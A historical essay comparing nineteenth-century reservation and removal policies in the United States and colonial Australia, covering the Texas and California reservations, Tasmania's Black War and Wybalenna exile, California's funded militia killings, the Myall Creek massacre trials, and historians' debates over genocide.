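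The treaties left the Sioux a reservation on the upper Minnesota River. Lea and Ramsey promised that it was remote enough to be safe from white pressure for many years, but they also predicted that white settlement would gradually close in, destroy the game and compel the Sioux to farm. The Senate then struck out the reservation, showing little care for providing the refuge that confinement was supposed to offer. According to the Office of Indian Affairs' *Report of Commissioner of Indian Affairs, 1859*, the Senate paid the Sioux ten cents an acre for that land too and told the president to find them a home somewhere else. Nobody found one, and the Sioux lived on the land "without a rightful home" until 1854, when the government let them stay.

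### The act and the treaty of 1851

The Indian Appropriations Act, which the U.S. Congress passed on February 27, 1851, created no reservations, although popular histories often date the reservation system to it. It also contains no statement of reasons. Most of the act is a list of payments due under old treaties, including salt, tobacco and blacksmiths' iron. The rest replaced 23 agents and sub-agents east of the Rocky Mountains with 17 better-paid agents, added four for New Mexico and one for Utah, and extended the laws on trade with Indians to those two territories. French describes the same law as providing $100,000 for treaties with the prairie tribes and $25,000 for California, but that money came from an appropriation printed separately, a couple of pages earlier in the statute book.

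The officials spent part of the $100,000 at Fort Laramie, on the road to Oregon. In September 1851 the superintendent David Mitchell camped there for eighteen days with the Sioux, Cheyenne, Arapaho, Crow and other tribes, several of them old enemies. In the treaty, the tribes let the United States build roads and forts in their country, promised not to attack travelers, and accepted the presents from the council as full payment for the buffalo, timber and grass that emigrants had already destroyed. The treaty also assigned each tribe a huge territory with vague boundaries, but the government did not try to keep anyone inside them. Mitchell valued the boundaries partly because the government could use them to decide which tribe to blame for a raid.

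In return the tribes were to get $50,000 a year in goods for fifty years, or $2.5 million in all. Mitchell defended this first "on the score of economy, to say nothing of justice or humanity". A war on the plains would cost many millions, he wrote, and he cited the war in Florida as a lesson. He also argued at length from humanity, writing that whites were taking away the tribes' whole means of support. He wanted to save "some portion of these ill-fated tribes" by gradually turning them into herders and farmers, and he asked for fifty years because he thought a fair trial would take that long.

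By Mitchell's own count, the payment came to about a dollar a person. Ramsey, negotiating with the Chippewa that same autumn, thought ten dollars a person was the least that would do any good, since it would buy each of them a blanket for the winter. In 1852 the Senate cut the term from fifty years to ten, which reduced the guaranteed total to $500,000, but kept the provisions for roads and forts. Mitchell had wanted the payments both to get emigrants safely past the tribes and to change how the tribes lived. Ten years might be enough for the first aim, but he did not think it was enough for the second.

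### The Texas reservations

Texas had kept its public land when it joined the Union, so the federal government could not set any aside for Indians without the state's consent. In 1851 Lea wrote that the Texas tribes had to "starve or steal". He thought they had a right to live somewhere, most clearly on land their ancestors had occupied for countless generations. Federal officials used different arguments with the state. A letter in *Indian Papers of Texas and the Southwest, Vol. V* recommends gathering the scattered tribes in one place because it would protect citizens from raids and encourage settlers to take up the land the Indians left.

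Texas agreed in 1854 to provide land for reservations. The federal agent Robert Neighbors and an army officer chose sites on the upper Brazos River with the help of tribal leaders, who wanted protection and somewhere to plant corn. Caddo, Anadarko, Waco, Tawakoni and Tonkawa people settled on one reservation, and some of the southern Comanche on another about forty miles away. On the Brazos reservation, families built houses and raised crops and cattle. In 1858 about a hundred of its men rode with the Texas Rangers against Comanche who had stayed on the plains.

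None of this protected them from settlers, who blamed the reservations for continued raids on the frontier. In December 1858 a party of whites attacked a sleeping camp of Brazos people who had permission to be off the reservation. They killed seven, and nobody stood trial. In May 1859 John Baylor, who had lost his post as a Comanche agent, led about 250 armed men onto the Brazos reservation. Federal soldiers confronted them and they withdrew, killing two elderly people on their way out. The residents then chased them and fought them for several hours.

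That summer Neighbors took the people of both reservations, about 1,400 in all, north across the Red River under army escort. They left behind their houses and much of their stock. The government put them on land it had leased from the Choctaw and Chickasaw. Federal orders in *Indian Papers of Texas and the Southwest, Vol. III* called for separate reservations there, each holding "only so much land as may be necessary". Commissioner Alfred Greenwood wrote that the government had moved them "to prevent their extermination by bands of persons organized for the purpose". On his way back, Neighbors was shot dead by someone who, Greenwood supposed, hated him for defending the Indians. Congress had already refused to pay for a third Texas reservation, and Greenwood recommended giving up on the state altogether.

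Cost alone explains this badly, because the cheapest course was to leave the Brazos people to Baylor. They had little political influence, employers had no great need of them, and no church lobby in Texas was speaking for them. The government still sent soldiers and wagons. It had some practical reasons to protect them, since the Brazos men were useful scouts and would have been dangerous enemies. But Greenwood's stated reason also fits what the government did, and Neighbors clearly meant it. The government saved their lives, but it did so by giving their attackers the empty reservation they had demanded.

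### Cheap land and live Indians

Greenwood was writing about the tribes of the central plains, where a gold rush near Pikes Peak had begun, when he said there was no alternative to reservations except extermination. He then warned that hungry tribes would rob travelers, and that the resulting war would kill many people and cost far more than settling the tribes on reservations. He also reported that newly approved treaties in the Pacific Northwest had added nearly 59 million acres to the public land at about five and a half cents an acre.

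In most of these documents, the threat came from settlers and hunger. Medill, Lea and Greenwood described citizens whom the government was unwilling to stop, not an army waiting for orders to kill everyone. Florida had shown how expensive such orders would be. In Kansas, eastern tribes were living on land that the government had promised no state or territory would ever include. From 1853, the government bought back more than 25 million acres there from them and their neighbors. When about 250 whites settled illegally on the Kansa tribe's reservation, Greenwood decided it was impossible to keep them off and negotiated a treaty in which the tribe gave up 200,000 acres.

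Confinement was an alternative to extermination mainly because the federal government had ruled out a third course, enforcing the treaties against its own citizens. The desire for cheap land and open roads explains the timing, location and small size of reservations better than mercy does. Concern for the tribes' survival did help persuade officials to provide some land, some food and occasionally an escort, but usually where this did not require them to keep land from whites who wanted it.

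## Tasmania: war, capture and exile, 1824–1847

In 1803 Britain founded a convict colony in Tasmania, which was called Van Diemen's Land until 1856. Britain never bought land from the Aboriginal people or signed a treaty with them, and it later granted their hunting grounds to settlers. At first the colony was small and the fighting sporadic. Between 1815 and 1830 the number of colonists grew from about 2,000 to 24,000, and their farms and sheep runs spread over nearly a third of the island.

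Convicts did most of the farm work, so the colonists had little use for Aboriginal labor. But white men outnumbered white women six to one in 1822, and stockmen and sealers kidnapped Aboriginal women. *Frontier Conflict in Van Diemen's Land* (Clements, 2013) considers the abductions a key source of the violence that colonists later named the Black War. Aboriginal men fought back to avenge the abductions and resist the invasion, and increasingly to get food and blankets. They attacked colonists fewer than twice a year before 1824 and about 250 times in 1830.

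Aboriginal bands raided huts by day, and colonists attacked camps by night, when they could find them by their campfires. In one attack, probably in 1827, fourteen neighbors crept up on a camp of about a dozen people, fired together at three in the morning and then rushed in, using their muskets as clubs. At daylight they counted eleven dead.

Nobody knows how many people died, because few colonists reported such killings. Clements estimates that about 1,000 Aboriginal people lived in the east of the island before the war and about 100 survived it. He attributes about 600 of the deaths to colonists, but thinks the figure could be anywhere from 400 to 1,000. The historian Lyndall Ryan puts the toll at 878 Aboriginal people and 201 colonists between 1823 and 1834. Keith Windschuttle argued in 2002 that massacres were rare and that more settlers than Aboriginal people died. Ryan (2009) disputes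 this.

### Martial law

George Arthur, who governed the colony from 1824 to 1836, began by threatening to prosecute anyone who murdered Aboriginal people, but the authorities prosecuted only one colonist in the whole war. In January 1828 Arthur told the Colonial Office in London that whites had started the violence and the government ought therefore to put up with a great deal. Some colonists wanted him to ship the Aboriginal people to an island in Bass Strait, north of Tasmania. Arthur thought banishing them would greatly aggravate the injuries they had already suffered, and he instead proposed a reserve on the remote northeast coast, with food, clothing and protection for those who stayed inside it.

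He dropped the reserve within three months, saying the tribes were too hostile to each other to share it. In April he ordered all Aboriginal people out of the settled districts, and in November he declared martial law against those who remained. He ordered soldiers to use their weapons only if nothing else would make people leave, and to spare women and children. From February 1830 the government paid £5 for each adult captured alive and £2 for each child.

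These rules had little effect in the bush. Parties of soldiers and convicts looked for campfires and attacked at dawn, and Clements finds that these attacks nearly always ended in shooting, regardless of orders. Many colonists wanted to stop pretending to follow the rules. So That We Remember's *February 26* quotes Edward Curr, who ran the colony's largest company, predicting that colonists would have to "undertake a war of extermination", though he called the prospect dreadful. At a public meeting in Hobart, the capital, in September 1830, the colony's solicitor-general said that the government should exterminate the Aboriginal people if it could not capture them.

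### The Black Line

By then Arthur had given in to the demand for a decisive campaign. On October 7, 1830, about 2,200 men began to sweep the settled districts in a front some 200 miles long. About 550 were soldiers and 1,200 were convicts, most of whom had no choice about taking part. The National Museum of Australia estimates that the force was a tenth of the white population. Arthur planned to drive the hostile bands southeast onto the Tasman Peninsula, which connects to the rest of the island by a narrow neck of land, and keep them there. He stated in his orders that the object was to capture people, not to injure or destroy them.

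The line soon broke up in mountains and forest that nobody had properly mapped. Men went days without food, wore out their shoes and deserted. One night the sentries fired about 200 rounds after a soldier mistook a possum for the enemy. When Arthur called off the operation on November 26, his men had captured two Aboriginal people and killed two others, all in one ambush. Aboriginal bands had meanwhile made at least 50 attacks, some of them behind the line. The campaign cost half the colonial government's annual revenue, according to a summary of a lecture by Clements published by the Royal Society of Tasmania (2011).

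Some historians credit the Line with frightening the survivors into surrendering later. Attacks fell to about 70 in 1831, but by then very few people were left to make them. Clements also counts several dozen attacks in the country the Line had just swept.

As the campaign failed, Arthur wrote to London that the colony could at least console itself with having tried to save the Aboriginal people from extermination. If the government could neither win them over nor catch them, he explained, "self-preservation will compel the inhabitants to destroy them." Like the American commissioners of the 1850s, he treated killing by settlers as something a government could not prevent and had to plan for.

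### The indelible stain

While the Line was still in the field, the colonial secretary, Sir George Murray, wrote in the best-known letter of the war that he feared the Aboriginal people might soon be extinct. He warned that any policy with their extinction as its "avowed" or "secret object" would leave "an indelible stain upon the character of the British government." By 1830, British statesmen were starting to debate whether settler colonies could be justified at all, as *Colonialism and Catastrophe, 1830* (Curthoys 2018) describes.

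Murray was answering reports Arthur had sent in April. His letter, dated November 5, had to travel halfway around the world, so it cannot have restrained the Line. It also offered Arthur little help, since Murray refused to transfer a detachment of soldiers from Western Australia and said settlers who wanted military protection should pay the soldiers' bonus themselves. He had already approved martial law. His successor, Lord Goderich, learned of the Line in 1831 and regretted only that it had failed.

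Fear of disgrace affected Arthur, but mostly before Murray expressed it. Clements thinks that Arthur resisted using force for years partly because he sympathized with the Aboriginal people and partly because he expected a rebuke from London. That would explain why he kept ordering his men to take prisoners when senior colonists were calling for extermination. London's disapproval limited the aims a governor could openly pursue, but it did not stop him from using soldiers to drive people off their land, or give him a way to control the stockmen who did much of the killing.

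### Robinson's offer

George Augustus Robinson, a builder and lay preacher, succeeded where the army had failed. From 1830 he walked through the bush with a party of Aboriginal envoys, including Truganini and Woorrady from Bruny Island, and tried to talk to the bands still free. By early 1831 he was confident that he could persuade all the Aboriginal people remaining in Tasmania, about 700 by his estimate, to leave within two or three years.

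This revived the plan for an island in Bass Strait that Arthur had rejected in 1828. The chief justice, John Pedder, opposed it. He wanted to negotiate with the tribes where they lived and to station a European agent with each, to protect them and discourage attacks. He also warned that people sent to an island would pine away. Arthur told London that even if they did, "it is better that they should meet with their death in that way", with every kindness, than that colonists should kill them in revenge for further raids.

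On December 31, 1831, Robinson's party found the last of the Big River and Oyster Bay peoples, the colony's most feared enemies. Woolaytopinnyer, the wife of one of the envoys, persuaded the 16 men, nine women and one child to give themselves up. When they walked into Hobart a week later, a newspaper noted how surprised its readers would be, since some had imagined thousands of them. The government had offered peace to an enemy it believed to be far stronger. Their armed strength had helped to win them that offer, but once they surrendered they had no way to enforce it.

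Robinson then set out to remove the people of the west. After a hostile encounter in September 1832, he decided to use force if persuasion failed. Some of these people, in the southwest, had hardly fought the colonists, and no settlers were waiting for their land, so neither security nor greed explains their removal very well. Arthur believed that settlers would eventually kill them if they stayed, which makes the western removals the clearest case in Tasmania of officials acting from conscience. But disease killed many of the captives in temporary camps before they reached their final place of exile.

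### Was there an agreement?

In early 1846 eight of the exiles petitioned Queen Victoria as the free Aboriginal inhabitants of Van Diemen's Land. They wrote that they "were not taken Prisoners but freely gave up our Country" to Arthur after defending themselves. They said that Robinson had made an agreement with them on Arthur's behalf and that they had kept their side of it.

The petitioners were writing about fourteen years after the surrender, to stop Henry Jeanneret, a superintendent they disliked, from returning to run their settlement. But official papers from 1831 support much of their account. Arthur reported that Robinson would offer the bands food, clothing and protection if they kept the peace or went to the island. Arthur's advisory committee recorded that Robinson meant to promise them a safe country where they could hunt as they pleased. Robinson wrote in his journal for August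 1831 that he had told the leader Mannalargenna people could stay in their own districts, with a white man to look after them, if they stopped attacking colonists. This was very close to Pedder's plan, and the government did not carry it out.

The historian Henry Reynolds concludes from such evidence that the war ended in a negotiated settlement, and that the envoys were a peace party trying to save their people. Clements doubts that this was the envoys' aim, noting that few of them had relatives among the bands they were looking for and that several regarded those bands as enemies. Woorrady urged Robinson to capture the people of the southwest.

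There is strong evidence that Robinson made promises, at least in the east, where he relied on persuasion. But he did not put them into a treaty, and he had advised the government that the chiefs had too little authority over their people for a treaty to hold. Arthur wrote in 1832 that it had been "a fatal error" not to make one when the colony began. Without a treaty, the exiles had no document to hold the government to, and Robinson left for a better post on the mainland in 1839.

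### Wybalenna

The government settled the exiles on Flinders Island, in Bass Strait, and in 1833 moved them to a site there called Wybalenna. Almost 300 people had surrendered to Robinson by early 1835. Estimates of how many lived at Wybalenna range from about 180 to 220. About 130 died there, mostly of respiratory disease, and few children were born. Only 47 people were left when the government closed the settlement in 1847.

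So That We Remember's *April 6* describes Arthur's instructions of 1836 that the exiles should want for nothing, so that they would not die out. They had a doctor, a school and convicts to do most of the heavy work, and they could hunt across the island. The government had no policy of starving them, but it kept them there while they died, as Pedder had warned they would.

*'Me Write Myself'* (Stevens 2017) draws on the exiles' own writing, including letters, sermons and a newspaper, to show that Wybalenna was more than a place of dying. The exiles kept their languages and customs, took up the parts of European culture they wanted, and regarded themselves as a free people, not as prisoners. The petition of 1846 prompted an inquiry, and the government dismissed Jeanneret and decided to close the settlement.

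About 200 men met in Launceston, the main town in the north, to protest against the survivors' return. They spoke of savages escaping into the bush to resume the war. The government overruled them and in October 1847 moved the 47 people to Oyster Cove, a former convict station south of Hobart. By then the exiles were no danger to anyone, and officials lost interest in them. Fewer than twenty were still alive at Oyster Cove ten years later.

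### The committee in London

Britain's humanitarian lobby took up the treatment of native peoples in the colonies just as the last removals were ending. Its core was the network of evangelical Christians, Quakers and missionary societies that had campaigned against slavery, which Parliament voted in 1833 to abolish in most of the empire. In 1835 their leader in the House of Commons, Thomas Fowell Buxton, persuaded the House to appoint a Select Committee on Aborigines, which he chaired. The committee's final report, in 1837, objected to isolating Indigenous people on reserves.

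The committee used Van Diemen's Land as a warning of what happened when colonists took a country without restraint. Its report treated the Aboriginal people as the wronged party but, as Stevens points out, blamed lower-class whites for the violence. That was partly fair, since convict stockmen and sealers had committed many of the worst crimes, but the officials who had granted the land and declared martial law escaped blame.

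The committee wanted the Crown and its governors to be responsible for native peoples, because colonial legislatures answered to settlers. It advised against treaties, arguing that the two sides were too unequal, whereas Arthur had come to think that an early treaty might have prevented the war. It also recommended official protectors for the Aboriginal people of mainland Australia. The government made Robinson chief protector in the district around Melbourne, soon after New South Wales hanged seven men for the Myall Creek massacre (covered in a later section). The lobby had become strong enough to change policy on the mainland, but too late to help the Tasmanians.

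### The dispute over genocide

Historians who disagree about genocide in Tasmania mostly disagree about what the government intended. Reynolds took the title of his book on the question, *An Indelible Stain*, from Murray's letter. The encyclopedia article *Black War* summarizes his position as being that Arthur was determined to defeat the Aboriginal people and take their land, but that there is little evidence he wanted to destroy them as a race. Ryan puts more weight on the killings. She studied massacres near the Meander River in June 1827 and concludes that they were probably organized and that the authorities sanctioned them.

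Reynolds is probably right about Arthur, who spent heavily on capturing people he could have left the stockmen to kill. But that does not settle the question for the whole colony, where some colonists openly called for extermination, others killed whole camps, and the government almost never punished them. The exile is harder to classify. Under the United Nations definition, deadly conditions count as genocide only if someone imposed them to destroy the group, and Arthur's letter about pining away shows only that he accepted the deaths.

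The colonists did not destroy the Aboriginal Tasmanians, although for a century most writers said that they had. Others outlived Truganini, who died in 1876 and became famous as the last of her people. Fanny Cochrane Smith, who was born at Wybalenna, lived until 1905 and has many descendants. Other families descend from Aboriginal women who lived with sealers on the Bass Strait islands. The National Museum of Australia puts the Aboriginal population of Tasmania today at 25,000 or more.

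## California: state-funded killing and federal reservations, 1846–1873

The United States seized California from Mexico in 1846. When the gold rush began two years later, about 150,000 Indians and 15,000 other people lived there. By 1860 the newcomers numbered 380,000. Only about 35,000 Indians were left, according to estimates the historian Brendan Lindsay collects in *Serranus Clinton Hastings in Eden and Round Valleys* (2021).

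For his book *An American Genocide*, the historian Benjamin Madley counted killings incident by incident from newspapers, army records and other accounts. He reports in Truthout's *The Hidden History of How California Was Built on Genocide* that vigilantes, state militiamen and soldiers killed at least 9,492 to 16,094 Indians between 1846 and 1873, many of them in more than 370 massacres. Indians killed fewer than 1,500 non-Indians in those years. Madley told Newsweek that these were conservative estimates, and they leave out unrecorded killings. But even the higher figure is less than a seventh of the fall in the Indian population. Disease, hunger and exposure killed most of the others, often after settlers had driven them from their sources of food.

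### Paying for the expeditions

In April 1850 California's first legislature passed laws on the militia and volunteer companies. Settlers who wanted to attack nearby Indians could hold a meeting, elect a captain and petition the governor. If the governor approved, the state owed the men wages and owed local merchants and ranchers for supplies. According to Lindsay, a private's pay was $5 a day, plus $1 for his horse. By the late 1850s a miner averaged about $3 a day.

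Governor Peter Burnett called out the militia twice in 1850. He said emigrants were arriving exhausted and needed protection, and that families would stop coming if they heard California would not help them. In January 1851 he told the legislature to expect a "war of extermination" to continue "until the Indian race becomes extinct." In a longer extract printed by Red Lake Nation News (2016), Burnett describes a man who works all day, cannot guard his property all night, and turns to extermination after a few robberies. Burnett expressed "painful regret" and said nobody could prevent it, although he commanded the militia and his government was already paying for expeditions.

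In *The California Militia and "Expeditions Against the Indians", 1850*, Johnston-Dodds (2002) shows from the state comptroller's accounts that the expeditions of 1850 to 1852 cost $843,573. California did not have the money, so the legislature authorized a $500,000 loan in 1851 and $600,000 in bonds the next year, with bondholders earning 7 or 12 percent interest. The state then asked Congress for repayment, and in 1854 Congress agreed to cover up to $924,259, everything California had spent by the start of that year. In 1861 Congress took up a further $449,606 for expeditions between 1854 and 1859, and paid just over half. Federal officials objected that the state had paid its volunteers far more than the army paid its soldiers.

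The people who asked for an expedition therefore did not expect to pay for it, and some expected to profit. Fighting also cost less than it had in Florida or Ohio, because California's Indians lived in hundreds of small communities and had few guns. An 1856 editorial in a San Francisco newspaper, quoted in US Deadly Events' *White genocide of Yuki Natives, Round Valley, Mendocino Co., CA*, called extermination "the quickest and cheapest remedy." When the state would not pay, some towns raised money themselves, including Shasta City, which offered $5 for an Indian's head.

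### The secret treaties

Congress had meanwhile sent three commissioners to make treaties. The government could not move California's Indians farther west, so the commissioners thought it had to either exterminate or "domesticate" them, according to Daily Kos' *Indians 101* (2015). In 1851 and early 1852 the commissioners negotiated eighteen treaties. The Indians who signed gave up their claims to most of the state in return for promised livestock, tools and more than eight million acres of reservations. One treaty described by the Mechoopda Tribe set aside 227 square miles and promised a hundred milk cows.

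The state's politicians did not want Indians to have land that might be good for farming or contain gold. John Weller, one of California's senators, told the Senate that no white man would respect the treaties if there was gold on the land. Opponents also objected that the treaties would cost millions of dollars and that the United States had already acquired the land from Mexico. On July 8, 1852, the Senate rejected all eighteen treaties. It also ordered the texts kept secret, and lifted the order only in January 1905, according to the catalog entry for *California. 18 treaties made with Indians in California, 1851, 1852* (1905). Some of the signers had already moved to the promised reservations, and nobody told them that the government no longer considered itself bound.

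The anthropologist Robert Heizer, whom the Pechanga Band quotes, called the whole process "a farce from beginning to end". The commissioners spoke none of the signers' languages, and the signers may not have understood what ceding land meant. The argument that the United States had already acquired the land from Mexico resembled the claim Congress had dropped in Ohio, but no group in California was strong enough to make Congress pay.

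### Beale's reservations

Edward Beale, the first federal superintendent of Indian affairs in California, proposed a cheaper plan in 1852. Indians would live on small military reservations, guarded by soldiers, and grow their own food. The next year Congress provided $250,000 and authorized five reservations of no more than 25,000 acres each, in total less than a sixtieth of the land in the treaties. The reservations remained federal property, so the government could close them at any time.

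Beale opened the first reservation at Tejon, in the mountains north of Los Angeles, and lost his post in 1854. He later built a ranch of about 300,000 acres in the area. Worden (2015), in *Treaty with the Castake, Texon, Etc., 1851*, notes that some of the Indians whose leaders had signed the Tejon treaty ended up working on the ranch.

His successor, Thomas Henley, had seven reservations running by 1858 and reported great success. Two federal investigators found that few Indians lived on them, that those who did lived in squalor, and that officials were using Indian labor and government supplies on their own farms. The government dismissed Henley in June 1859 but never prosecuted him. Congress reacted to the fraud by cutting the Indian affairs budget for the whole state to $50,000, which mostly hurt the Indians Henley had cheated. A state committee estimated in 1860 that about a quarter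 of California's Indians lived on reservations. If so, Congress was providing less than six dollars a year for each Indian on a reservation.

### Round Valley

Round Valley lies in the mountains of Mendocino County, in the country of the Yuki, who numbered perhaps 6,000 before the gold rush. The first white men known to have entered the valley, in 1854, killed forty people. Two years later Henley set up a reservation there, the Nome Cult Farm, and invited friends to settle around it.

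Serranus Hastings, the first chief justice of California, was one of Henley's business partners. He bought Eden Valley, just to the south, and sent in hundreds of horses and cattle. The herds ate the grass whose seeds the Yuki gathered, and settlers' hogs ate the acorns. In late 1858 Hastings's stock manager, H. L. Hall, hired Yuki men to carry loads from Ukiah, about forty miles away, and promised them a shirt each. He never gave them the shirts, and he whipped two who complained. Soon afterward Yuki killed some of the horses. Hall and three neighbors attacked a village and killed about ten people.

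The army sent Lieutenant Edward Dillon to the valley in January 1859 with fewer than twenty men. That spring he passed on a secondhand report that a party organized with Hall had killed 240 Indians in two weeks, but he did not vouch for the number. In June his commander, Major Edward Johnson, reported that settlers had killed more than 600 Indians since 1857. Johnson wrote that "the Indians and not the whites require protection."

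The officers did try to provide it. Early in 1859 Dillon arrested a settler who had badly beaten an Indian on the reservation. The next day 25 men rode up to demand the prisoner. Dillon, who had 15 soldiers, threatened to fire on anyone who tried to take the man. The prisoner escaped anyway, and Dillon decided it was too dangerous to arrest him again. After Henley complained about the officers, the War Department reprimanded Johnson and forbade the soldiers to arrest citizens, allowing them only to escort trespassers off the reservation. In March, when a settler raped a Yuki girl there, Dillon wrote that he did not see what he could do under his latest orders.

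He had no such difficulty with Indians, and later testified that he had felt authorized to punish them "to any extent". That same month his men went looking for stolen hogs and surrounded a hut. Someone inside shot a soldier with an arrow. The soldiers burned the hut and killed two men, but found no sign of the hogs.

In April Hastings helped organize petitions for a volunteer company. One petition claimed that the Yuki had killed at least seventy whites in two years. Weller, who was now governor, asked the army for more troops. General Newman Clarke replied that his officer in Round Valley could not confirm that Indians had killed even one white person since January. Clarke had soldiers available but would not spend public money to send them without evidence that anyone needed them.

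Weller nevertheless authorized a company, the Eel River Rangers, in June. Led by Walter Jarboe, the Rangers began attacking villages in July, before Jarboe had his commission. Weller told him in September to spare women and children, and in October reminded him that his orders were not "to wage a war of extermination". But Jarboe had been sending him counts of the dead, and Weller did not disband the company until January 1860. Jarboe then billed the state $11,743 for five months' work, in which he said his men had killed 283 Indians in 23 fights. No Rangers were killed. That April the legislature voted about $9,300 toward the company's debts.

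The Rangers also took hundreds of prisoners, mostly to reservations. They usually killed the men and confined the women and children, so in Round Valley confinement was part of the same campaign as the killing. Confinement suited both partners, since Hastings wanted the Yuki off his pastures and Henley had used reservation Indians as unpaid workers.

A legislative committee investigated in early 1860. Hall testified that his party had taken women and infants prisoner and then killed them. Four of the five members concluded that the killings were a "slaughter" of people who did not resist, not a war. Nobody was charged, although several men had admitted killings under oath.

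The reservation was not much safer. One of Hastings's employees testified that Indians who worked an eight-hour day got six ears of corn and those who did not work got nothing. In a lecture summarized in USC Dornsife's *Benjamin Madley presents on the genocide of California Indians*, Madley calculated that by 1860 workers' rations had fallen to between 160 and 390 calories a day, though the reservations had hundreds of cattle. At one point eight to ten people were dying every day. By 1864 only about 300 Yuki were left.

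### Workers, apprentices and captives

California was seriously short of labor in its early years because most men preferred to look for gold. This should have given employers a reason to keep Indians alive. In April 1850, the legislature tried to supply workers through the misleadingly named Act for the Government and Protection of Indians. Under the act, a justice of the peace could declare an Indian without money or a job a vagrant and auction off his labor for up to four months. A settler could also keep an Indian boy until 18 or a girl until 15, along with the child's earnings, if he satisfied a justice that the child's parents or "friends" had agreed freely. No court could convict a white man on an Indian's testimony, so parents had little chance of proving a kidnapping.

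In 1860 J. B. Lamar, the only dissenter on the Mendocino committee, proposed distributing Indians among white families as servants. The majority had asked for a law to protect Indians better, but the legislature extended the apprenticeship system to adults, including prisoners of war, for terms of ten years, and let masters keep boys taken under 14 until they were 25. Heizer estimated that settlers enslaved about 10,000 Indians under these laws before the state ended the apprenticeships in 1863.

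Demand for workers saved some lives. On New Year's Day 1859 a party of settlers, several of them drunk, came to Isaac Shannon's farm in Round Valley to kill the Indians living there. Shannon said he needed them for work. The men told him to choose the ones he wanted so they could kill the rest, but they left without killing anyone. But that autumn, some of Jarboe's men killed an Indian who had lived with Shannon for more than a year.

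The same demand gave people a motive to attack villages. A settler named William Scott testified that another of Hastings's managers had invited him on a raid to kill the old people in a village and "get the young ones and make something by it." Children sold for $50 to $250, and kidnappers often killed the parents. In 1855 Indian parents told Henley they thought his reservations were a trick to take their children. In 1862 a newspaper reported that Indian children were living in a quarter of the white households around Round Valley.

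Employers protected particular workers on their own land but had much less reason to protect their families. Captured children were worth money, but men who might come looking for them were a danger. As immigrants arrived in large numbers, ranchers could also hire them instead. Few employers in California needed a whole community to stay alive, and the labor explanation works only in those cases.

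### Washington's share of the blame

Madley argues in *Does the Mass Murder of Indigenous Americans in California Qualify as Genocide* that the killing was genocide and that both state and federal officials were responsible. The Nation's *Naming America's Own Genocide* notes that Madley's book makes this claim only for California between 1846 and 1873, not for American Indian policy as a whole. Madley thinks the federal role grew during the Civil War, when thousands of Californians joined the Union army but stayed in the state and fought Indians there. The North Coast Journal quotes a general's order from these campaigns to hang every captured Indian who had ever taken part in hostilities, but to spare women and children.

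Lindsay also calls the killing genocide but puts more weight on ordinary citizens, who used meetings, petitions and elections to get what they wanted. In this account the federal government was mainly guilty of apathy. It left Indian affairs to men like Henley and was unwilling to oppose white voters.

Gary Clayton Anderson, another historian of the American West, prefers the term "ethnic cleansing". He argues that the government had no policy of destroying Indians, because it wanted them off the land and generally accepted their removal or confinement. The existence of reservations and the conduct of officers like Johnson and Dillon fit this view, but the payments are harder to reconcile with it. By 1861, when Congress paid for the later expeditions, federal officials had received reports from Johnson and from Henley's investigators. Members of Congress were thus willing to pay after federal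 officers had warned of what volunteer companies did. This shows more than apathy, but it does not prove that they wanted Indians dead.

### A distant government with local voters

California's governors had less to fear from Washington than Governor Arthur in Tasmania, who at least worried about a reprimand from London. Tasmania's colonists had no seats in Parliament, but California's settlers helped choose the federal government, so its distance from them could not make it impartial. One of the state's two senators helped defeat the treaties and then, as governor, commissioned Jarboe.

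Federal officials still behaved differently from state officials. Clarke refused to send troops against the Yuki, and Johnson and Dillon sometimes intervened to protect Indians from settlers. They failed largely because their superiors had given them no authority over whites. But Congress made it easier for California to keep borrowing for expeditions, and the Senate had rejected the treaties that would have given Indians a legal claim to protection.

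The army closed its Round Valley post in June 1861, calling it an inefficient use of troops. In August 1862 settlers killed 23 Indians on the reservation, some with guns that the federal supervisor had lent them. The government declared martial law there and sent soldiers back to restore order only after this attack. In the *1863 Indian Affairs Report*, an official warned that whites were too hostile to let even peaceful Indians live in peace on some of the state's reservations. He had recommended enlarging the one at Round Valley, but the government eventually made it smaller to satisfy the squatters.

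## Massacres that became public, and what followed

The killings around Round Valley led to no trials, even though officers had reported them. A few other massacres became scandals, including the one at Sand Creek in Colorado. *The Beginning of the End* (Oman 2002) traces the peace commission that Congress sent to the Great Plains in 1867 back to that massacre. On this reading, exposure gave reformers the votes and offices they needed to replace killing with reservations. *Myall Creek massacre* (Museums of History NSW) describes a grimmer result in Australia, where the killing continued but the killers stopped boasting and hid the evidence more carefully.

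### Seven men hanged

On June 10, 1838, a free settler named John Fleming and eleven convict and former convict workers attacked Aboriginal people at Myall Creek, a cattle station in northern New South Wales. Several dozen had been camping there for over a month to escape violence nearby. The attackers roped together at least 28 of them, mostly women, children and old people, led them away, killed them and burned the bodies.

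The station's manager, William Hobbs, was one of three men who reported the massacre, according to the National Museum of Australia's *Myall Creek massacre*. Another was the settler Frederick Foot, who traveled to Sydney to tell the new governor, George Gipps. The British government had recently told its governors to treat Indigenous people as equals before the law, and Gipps sent a magistrate, who arrested all the attackers except Fleming.

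Landowners raised money for the defense. Davy, an Aboriginal man who worked at the station, was the only eyewitness who might have testified, but the court would not take an oath from a non-Christian. The jury acquitted all eleven men in 15 minutes. They had been on trial for killing a man, as *Henry Dangar and the Myall Creek massacre* explains, so the attorney general, John Plunkett, charged seven of them again with killing a child. A second jury convicted all seven, and the government hanged them in December.

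Plunkett wanted to try the other four, but Davy disappeared and the government gave up in the face of public anger. Fleming hid for a few years, then married and lived for another half century without facing trial. The government also did not punish Major James Nunn, whose party of soldiers and stockmen had killed more than 50 Aboriginal people at Waterloo Creek that January. The acting governor had sent Nunn to suppress Aboriginal attacks by whatever means he thought fit, and officials quietly shelved the investigation. The government punished only convict laborers and former convicts for the violence of 1838.

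The trials did not lead the colony to confine people instead of killing them. *Myall Creek Massacre and Memorial Site* quotes Lyndall Ryan's 1980 argument that the trials made squatters (stock farmers on Crown land) more determined to use that land without interference, and that the government finally lost control of their expansion in 1838.

### Counting massacres after 1838

Ryan later led a project at the University of Newcastle, in New South Wales, to map every frontier massacre in Australia between 1788 and 1930. The *Introduction* to the project's database defines a massacre as the deliberate killing, in one operation, of at least six people who had little means of defending themselves. The researchers chose six because hunting bands often had about twenty members, so six deaths could leave the rest unable to feed or protect themselves.

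Researchers searched newspapers, police files, settlers' diaries and Aboriginal accounts for evidence of Australian frontier massacres, and gave each massacre one to three stars for how well the sources supported it. When sources gave a range of deaths, they generally used the lowest figure. The final version of their list, from November 2024, records 438 massacre sites and at least 10,657 deaths. The overwhelming majority of the dead were Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people. Myall Creek was the only massacre for which attackers were convicted and hanged.

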